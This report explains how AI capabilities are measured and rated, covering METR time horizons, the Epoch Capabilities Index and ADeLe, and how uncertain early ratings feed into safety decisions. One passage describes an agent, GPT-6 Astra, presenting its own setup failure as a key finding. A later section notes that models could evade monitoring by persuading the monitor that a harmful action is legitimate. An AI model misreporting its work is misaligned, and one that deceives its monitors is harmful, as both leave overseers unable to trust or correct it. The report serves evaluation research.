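This is the Bradley-Terry model in its original form, where each player has a positive strength and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton therefore treats a task's duration as a Bradley-Terry score. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has 2 to 1 odds of succeeding at a one-hour task and 1 to 2 odds of succeeding at a four-hour task.

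Doubling the horizon adds β × ln 2 logits, or about 120 × β Elo points. When METR fitted one slope to all models, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, which implies a β of 0.84. At that slope, each doubling adds about 100 Elo points, and a model with eight times another's horizon is about 300 points stronger.

If each model has its own slope, the ranking of two models can depend on the success rate. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are 15 and 45 minutes, so the first model leads at 50% and trails at 80%. A shared slope rules this out and turns the formula into a Rasch model.

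*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. The people are skilled professionals but have no prior context for the tasks, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

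A horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR reported that the same method gave fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

### Three estimates near the ceiling

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, using the original suite of about 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

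| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 times shorter | 4.2 times longer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 times shorter | 5.5 times longer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 times shorter | 3.4 times longer |

The upper ends are well beyond METR's usual factor of two. Only five of the 228 tasks have an estimated length of 16 hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

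One of the original paper's main authors wrote in the January note that they had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, so an unusual mix of tasks affects both ratings. Even so, the author saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

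Raw results can still rule out a low rating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) lists 19 software tasks in the suite that are estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time and five never. A model with a horizon of two or three hours would be very unlikely to do that well. But the results can't distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 30, since both would produce a mixture of passes and failures on the same few tasks.

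### Why the intervals stretch upwards

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, then tasks within each family and runs of each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

For a model near the top of the suite, much more evidence constrains the low end of that range than the high end. A resample gives a low horizon only if its failures outweigh the model's many passes on tasks of one to eight hours, but it can give a high one just by leaving out a few of the long tasks that the model failed. The fitted curve may then still be above 50% at the end of the suite, in which case the horizon is extrapolated to the point where the curve would cross 50%.

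The formula adds to the asymmetry, because the slope is in the denominator. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a length at which the suite has plenty of tasks. If that point stays fixed, the 50% horizon is

h = 70 minutes × 4^(1/β)

| Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.6 hours |
| 0.6 | 11.8 hours |
| 0.4 | 37 hours |

Making the curve steeper by 0.2 cuts the horizon by 5 hours, and making it flatter by the same amount adds 25 hours. The suite lacks the long tasks needed to determine the slope at that end of the curve.

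Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's in relative terms, but that doesn't mean METR measured Mythos Preview better. Bootstrapping only resamples the tasks METR already has, so it can't show how the model would have done on 50-hour tasks that nobody had written, or whether the stated human times are right.

### The regularization mistake

A flatter curve was also the effect of the mistaken penalty on steep slopes that METR removed in March 2026. Its software had been choosing h and β to maximise

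C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. METR fixed the problem by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 17%, from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more. The penalty had generally made 80% horizons too short, because a flatter curve with the same overall pass rate drops below 80% sooner.

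At 100 Elo points per doubling, the largest cut to a recent model's horizon, 20%, equals only about 30 points. Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was well within its original uncertainty. The penalty affected the newest models most because they had the fewest long tasks to constrain their curves.

### Other defensible fits

In a March note on modelling assumptions, published after the correction, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. Using different curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The largest effects were on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the top of the task suite's difficulty range.

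| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None (corrected fit) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, better results on short tasks shorten the model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand greatly lowers the likelihood, so the fit flattens the whole curve to make such failures more probable, which lengthens the horizon. One remedy is to cap the predicted pass rate at 99.5%, much like the upper limit in the four-parameter model used to find faulty answer keys.

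A shared slope is the best supported of these changes. METR had found that it predicted best, and in Nguyen and Fithian's own tests it beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

The adjustment for noise is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. On the shared slope, the noise in an expert estimate gives the task's difficulty a standard error of about 150 Elo points, roughly the same as for a hard item calibrated on two dozen models.

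Random errors of this kind widen the intervals and also give too much credit to models that pass the tasks with the longest stated times, because those tasks are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high by chance. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% under the standard fit, but the note's estimate is so uncertain that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which caps every task length at eight hours, cut recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

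Most of these changes shorten the horizon, and the last row of the table is almost at the bottom of the bootstrap interval. At least one other change would lengthen it. METR discards failed human attempts, although a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

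ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for model horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about 120 Elo points on the shared slope.

The growth rate is much more reliable. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and leaves the trend unchanged. Errors that grow with task length could change the trend. Such an error would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether it did. METR's January note also warns that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration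 in 2025.

### Human time and AI difficulty

Even perfect human times would leave open whether a task that takes people twice as long is harder for AI by the same amount everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that it is. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the Rasch form, with one slope for all models, but gave each task a difficulty of

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

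where f is a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but never falls. The family and task effects are random terms that let two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A further parameter allows for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. All runs of a task ended the same way for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 20 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The figure of 100 Elo points per doubling is an average, and a doubling in the flat region takes far fewer points.

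In tests on task families left out of the fit, the spline models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original intervals. These are older models, so the reanalysis matters more for the history of AI progress than for the current frontier.

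Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's Rasch ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line fit, and matched them more closely than the spline model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable for ranking models and tracking progress than for measuring the length of tasks a model can do, such as "12 hours".

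The flat region shows that f can change slope, and nobody knows its shape for tasks longer than those in the suite. If f flattens again beyond 30 hours, a small gain in ability could multiply a model's horizon several times. If it steepens, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising. A straight-line fit can't detect either change.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do the opposite conversion, inferring human times from AI results. They fitted a 2PL model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time on the METR tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line explained 81% of the variation. They could then use the line to assign a human time to any task in the other benchmarks without timing anyone.

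On CyBench, where competition records give the time of the first human solution, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded ones. The inferred times were more accurate than estimates by Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 from the task descriptions. The best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly 1.4 to 2.5 hours by this method, and horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run trend.

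The agreement on the trend is only partly independent evidence, because the conversion to hours relies on METR's human times and carries over any error in them. The straight line is also a problem for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch, even though it explains 81% of the variation over a range from seconds to many hours. If a 3-minute task and a 20-minute task are about equally difficult for AI, we can't use that difficulty to work out how long each takes a human.

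BRIDGE can't extend the scale upwards by itself either. Liu and colleagues left out the CyBench tasks that no model had solved, because AI results don't give reliable difficulty estimates for them. Evaluators would need those tasks to measure a stronger model, and for now they can estimate the tasks' difficulty only by timing people or asking experts.

### The November 2026 suite

METR took that route in its next suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with appendices on difficulty estimation, time-horizon diagnostics and a modelling method called MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

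The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, compared with about fourfold at BRIDGE's six-month doubling time.

A horizon of around 40 hours is well above the 24-hour median of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026, and equal to that forecast's 80th percentile. It is well below the 100 hours that Cotra guessed in March, after seeing Opus 4.6's results. These comparisons are loose because both forecasts were for tasks like those in the old suite.

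Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are as noisy as the expert estimates in the old suite, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Errors that don't cancel are the greater concern here too. If experts consistently underestimate how long week-long projects take, every frontier model's horizon shifts by the same factor.

The meaning of human time also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that debugging a failing test is hard to divide among people, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that people can do at the same time. A model that can do each part, and keep good enough notes to combine them, might complete projects much longer than its measured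 horizon. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed grading long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give less credit for work that takes long only because it has many separate parts.

Open-ended tasks raise a different problem, because no automatic check can score them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Scored as pass or fail, the task would show no progress, like any other item that no model has passed. On METR's finer scale, the best designs rose from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suite has only a few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

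OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published two days before METR's report, it estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's internal work, less than a tenth of a working week. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on real work of about 9 and 16 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

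The ratios are rough because the internal figures cover different agents and different ways of judging success. But the choice of curve and noise in the human times move a horizon by a factor of two or three, so differences this large are hard to explain that way. They more likely reflect the kind of work, since developers can train models extensively on tasks that are scored automatically, as most tasks in METR's original suite are. Adding more of these tasks would narrow the interval around a new model's horizon without showing how the model performs on other kinds of work.

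## Combining several benchmarks in one rating

METR's horizon mostly covers software work that a computer can check. Evaluators can rate a model on a wider range of abilities by pooling existing scores from dozens of benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats each whole benchmark as one item and gives each model one number.

### The formula and the scale

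Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the 2PL applied to an average score instead of a single pass or fail. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

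Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so most comparisons between models are indirect. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the models that were tested on only one of them. The fit has about five scores for each parameter it estimates.

As with Elo, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The original paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. When Epoch launched it, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

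### Benchmarks as sensors

Because its curve is flat at both ends, a benchmark resembles a sensor that responds only within a certain range. If real scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of s, one benchmark's score gives the model's capability with an error of about

s / (α × score × (1 − score))

For the private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch's public data imply a slope of about 0.2 per ECI point and a scatter of about 4 percentage points. The formula then gives:

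| Score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Implied ECI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 162 | 0.8 points |
| 80% | 168 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 176 | 4 |
| 99% | 184 | 19 |

The last two errors are probably too large, because real scores vary less near the top of the curve than in the middle. Even so, the rating of a model that nearly completes the benchmark could fall anywhere in a wide range above the benchmark's difficulty.

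Benchmark designers have to trade range against precision. A thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow band of ability. If the same number of questions runs from easy to very hard, the benchmark stays useful for longer but has fewer questions at each level, so its scores are less precise. Pooling benchmarks of different difficulty avoids some of this trade-off if a new model has been tested on at least a few that suit its level.

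### Rules for new models

A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a general ECI. With only one, its rating would be the capability at which that benchmark's curve matches the score, so a few leaked answers or unusual skill at one kind of puzzle would directly raise the rating. Averaging over four scores reduces this error.

The rule doesn't depend on how informative the four scores are. Suppose all four benchmarks have the slope and scatter of FrontierMath Tier 4. The combined error is about 0.4 points if the model scores 50% on each, but the formula gives almost 5 points if it scores 98% on each. Five points is about a doubling of the time horizon at the launch-time rate. A strong model can therefore satisfy the rule with four old benchmarks that give little information about how strong it is.

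Epoch has a stricter rule for scores in a single domain, such as mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity. The model must have a normalized score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. This excludes models with near-perfect scores on every benchmark, the equivalent of a perfect record. But two benchmarks is still a small number, and a score of 95% leaves about five times as much error in the rating as a score of 50%. A model can also get a cybersecurity score without qualifying for a general one, because the cybersecurity index includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) warned readers to treat some of the cybersecurity scores with caution because they came from only a few tests.

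Neither rule removes the errors that new benchmarks cause. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The first model to score well on one is then rated too high until more results arrive. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and ARC-AGI-2 in the February forecasts.

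The choice of which scores to publish also matters most at the start, when many of a model's results come from its developer. Epoch reduces the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, both of which include unfavorable results. These measures don't help if a developer has trained a model to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

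A model's rating can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a rating of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 164. By 23 October, these had risen to 169 and 166. New results for the two models may explain some of the rise, and Epoch's joint refits of all the models may explain the rest. A three-point rise, like Astra's, corresponds to a time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

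In November Epoch switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives better-justified ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. If Astra still led Fable 5.1 by about three points, as it did in October, the 99% probability implies a standard error of about 1.3 points on that lead. These probabilities assume that a single number can describe a model.

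### One ability or several

Astra and Fable 5.1 don't fit that assumption very well. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch puts domain scores on the general scale, so Astra's mathematics performance matches what the index predicts for a model with a general score of 170. If Astra's first four results had all been in mathematics, its general rating would have started about four points too high. If they had all been in software engineering, it would have started about two points too low, and behind Fable 5.1.

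Ho and colleagues had already found such differences between developers. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The single number still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A general rating therefore gives a fair first estimate of a model's score on a well-used capability benchmark.

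A single number works much less well for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on eight of these benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that they can't tell clearly from their data whether there are two or three.

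Refusal strictness causes the most trouble for a combined score. Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models avoid refusing harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

Suppose an evaluator averages three benchmarks that reward refusal with one that penalizes over-refusal. A model that becomes more cautious about everything might gain 10 percentage points on each of the first three and lose 20 on the fourth. Its average would rise by 2.5 points, although it may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Any weighting depends on a judgement about how many needless refusals are worth one prevented harm, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and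 justifying the weights in any average.

### Behaviour and capability

A model's score on a refusal benchmark can change a great deal while its knowledge and skills stay the same. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not retrain the models but gave them a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the prompt applied to every item, estimated HarmBench ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1.69 logits takes a model from refusing half the time to refusing 84% of the time.

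Instructions and tools affect capability scores too. A better scaffold can bring out a skill that a plain prompt misses, and a tester can prompt a model to fail on purpose. But instructions alone can't give a model a skill it lacks. A model that completes a hacking exercise unaided can do that exercise, while a refusal shows only that the model declined under those conditions. Rewording the request or retraining the model may change the response.

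A single test can also mix up a model's skill with its willingness to attempt a task. If a model refuses a hacking task and the scorer counts that as a fail, its capability rating falls for a reason unrelated to skill. The first rating of a new model that often refuses may then be too low, and more items of the same kind won't correct it. An evaluator can count refusals separately, or test a version of the model without the safety training.

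### Epoch's test on its own work

Capability benchmarks can also miss abilities that matter in practice. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

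In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that work by the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They call this a failed task because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

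Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

How strong the evidence from the 17-point gap is depends on how noisy the tasks are. If each model took 11 tasks and its scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. The gap would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but could partly be luck. The comparison with October is evidence in the same direction, since Astra's index score rose between the two versions while its average on the work test stayed at 65%. That comparison is loose because Epoch drops tasks from the test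 once models can do them reliably, as it did with a basic charting task.

The difference is plausible because most of the benchmarks need answers that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Two models can therefore earn the same index score on well-defined problems and still differ in how well they plan an experiment or recognise that it has failed.

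### Are the points equal?

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points. Linearity matters because Epoch uses the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. In simulations, Epoch's method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

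The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any current scale has equal units, partly because step sizes depend on the curve used to relate capability to scores. Under the logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark takes about 2 logits of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes almost as much. Under the normal curve that Arpad Elo first used, the second step is about 25% smaller than the first. Both curves can fit benchmark scores about equally well, so the choice between them, and therefore the size of each step, is largely a convention.

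According to the essay, this has a minor effect in practice. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives much the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. A more serious difficulty is that people write benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. The index can distinguish faster progress from a change in the benchmarks only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data can rank the models but can't determine the distances between them.

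The ECI frontier has risen faster since 2024, about when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in the same period. The essay finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and suggests that the index may have tilted towards what the new models do best. Epoch found a similar acceleration in time horizons and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a separate machine-learning benchmark. The essay says the same kind of tilt could explain all three results, but calls its own evidence far from conclusive.

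According to the essay, fitting the Rasch model to benchmarks with equal slopes would produce a real unit, but only for answering benchmark questions. A model with twice the odds of solving a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily have twice the mathematical ability, just as a footballer who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football.

This objection matters most for comparing rates of progress. Judging whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2023 requires accurate distances across a wide range of the scale. The objection matters much less for judging which of two recent models is stronger, because that requires only their order, which the essay accepts as mostly sound. Forecasting the next model's starting value also depends on distances, but only over a short stretch, where even a distorted scale is nearly linear unless a batch of new benchmarks changes it.

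### Ability profiles

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) replaces the single rating with a profile. Its developers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and chose 18 dimensions, most of them mental skills or fields of knowledge. A language model then rated each question's demand on every dimension from 0 to 5, using written descriptions of the levels. In most fields of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study. The developers checked the ratings against human judgements on a subset of the questions.

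To score a new model on one dimension, ADeLe takes the questions where no other dimension has a higher demand level, and fits a curve of the model's pass rate against the demand level. The score is roughly the level at which the model would pass half of the questions. A language model rates the questions' difficulty using the descriptions, not other models' results. A new model's score therefore doesn't change when a competitor is released, and a new question can be used before any model has answered it. However, using a different language model as the rater could shift many scores together.

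ADeLe's difficulty ratings did about as well as other methods, or better, at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and their predictions worsened less on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But except on the Volume dimension, where one level usually means ten times as much human time, nobody has shown that the levels are equal units, with the step from 2 to 3 the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

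ADeLe contains no question above level 5, and by 2026 at least one model had passed that level on every dimension, so the highest scores are extrapolated from questions the models usually answer correctly. The questions are text-only and allow no outside tools. None of the 21 models with published profiles is from the Claude family. Failures can also count against the wrong ability. If a question demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, a model that fails because it is weak in natural sciences still loses credit for formal sciences.

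### The case for one number

Four scores are enough to give a new model a single overall rating, because models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. They are too few for a profile with 18 dimensions, or even for three domain scores unless the benchmarks happen to cover all three domains. Epoch AI points out that the index can be computed from existing results, without user votes or new tests. Because it links easy benchmarks to hard ones, it can also compare models from different years that no single test could separate.

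The combined rating also predicts results it wasn't built from. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, it explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%. Under the launch-time rule that the horizon doubles every 5 points, a model rated 174 would have a horizon of about 64 hours, extrapolating from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found in November that the best models manage tasks of about a working week, which is lower than that estimate by less than a factor of two.

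An evaluator can keep these advantages by using the general score as the starting value for narrower ratings. In Lee's figures, Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering were both within four points of its general score. A new model's cybersecurity rating could start at its general score, with a prior a few points wide, and then be adjusted using results from cybersecurity benchmarks where the model solves some but not all of the tasks.

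## Using early ratings in safety decisions

Developers and outside evaluators rely on capability estimates to judge whether a model is safe to use. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as low. METR published its assessment of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR's reasoning fails if the capability estimates are too low.

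METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk. Anthropic had used a benchmark of "covert capabilities" to estimate whether models could evade its internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor proxy because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which later appeared in real incidents.

A second review covered the automation of AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. According to the investor news feed Webull, the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun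 to "saturate".

Evidence that arrives after release can support a conclusion first based on a weak estimate, but an evaluator deciding before release doesn't have that evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and found the evidence inadequate. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own later evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

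### Two passes out of six

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an ability of 2, and the evaluator has six items of difficulty 2. A new model passes two of them. With a normal prior of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the MAP estimate solves

2 − 6P = (θ − μ) / σ²

where P is the chance of passing one of the items. The table gives the result for three priors, treating the distribution of ability after the test as a bell curve.

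| Prior | Chance above the danger level before the test | Estimated ability | Chance above the level after the test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2% | 0.7 | 3% | 1.9 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 26% | 2.6 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 31% | 1.2 | 19% | 2.7 |

The upper bound is one-sided, with a 5% chance that the model's ability is higher.

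With the first prior, the test hardly changed the chance that the model is dangerous, so the 3% comes almost entirely from the assumption that the new model resembles older ones. A reader who saw only that figure might think that six hard items had shown the model to be safe. The second prior suits a flagship model whose predecessor was already close to the danger level.

A single crashed run or lucky guess could also change the decision. With one more pass, the chance would be 11% under the first prior and 50% under the second.

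With more items, the two priors would give closer results. If the model passed 20 of 60 such items, the chance would be about 0.2% under the first prior and 0.7% under the second. But if each item is a day-long task, the evaluator may have to decide long before the model has attempted all 60.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

A missed crossing means using a dangerous model without the precautions it needs. A false alarm means delaying or restricting a model that was safe. Let R be the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. If the precautions work, they are worth taking when the chance that the model is above the danger level exceeds

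1 / (1 + R)

If a missed crossing is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary precaution (R = 10), this threshold is 9%, and the evaluator should take precautions under the second and third priors but not under the first. The first two priors lead to different decisions whenever R is between about 3 and 30. If R is higher, even a 3% chance justifies precautions, so the evaluator doesn't need to decide which prior is right.

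Evaluators can also compare pass marks without choosing a prior. The next table shows how often each rule would misclassify a model exactly at the danger level and a model 1 logit below it.

| Rule for clearing the model | Clears a model at the danger level | Raises an alarm about a model 1 logit below |
|---|---|---|
| No passes in 6 items | 2% | 85% |
| At most 1 pass in 6 | 11% | 51% |
| At most 2 passes in 6 | 34% | 20% |
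| At most 22 passes in 60 | 3% | 3% |

With six items, lowering the pass mark means clearing fewer dangerous models but flagging more safe ones. An evaluator who clears models with two or fewer passes will miss a third of those exactly at the danger level. With 60 items, both mistakes become rare.

False alarms limit how cautious the rule can be, because they delay useful work and staff who have seen several may ignore a real one. If missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (R = 1,000), the threshold is 0.1%, and even a model that passed only 20 of 60 items would not be cleared. A developer who believes the difference is that large needs safeguards that work even if the capability estimate is wrong, because a realistic amount of testing won't bring the chance below the threshold.

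An early warning threshold is a partial solution. If the developer plans to start preparing safeguards at an ability of 1 logit, it can notice somewhat late that the model has passed 1 and still be ready before it reaches 2. The gap between the two thresholds has to cover both the error in the rating and the improvement expected before the next test, so one logit could be too small if progress is fast and tests are infrequent.

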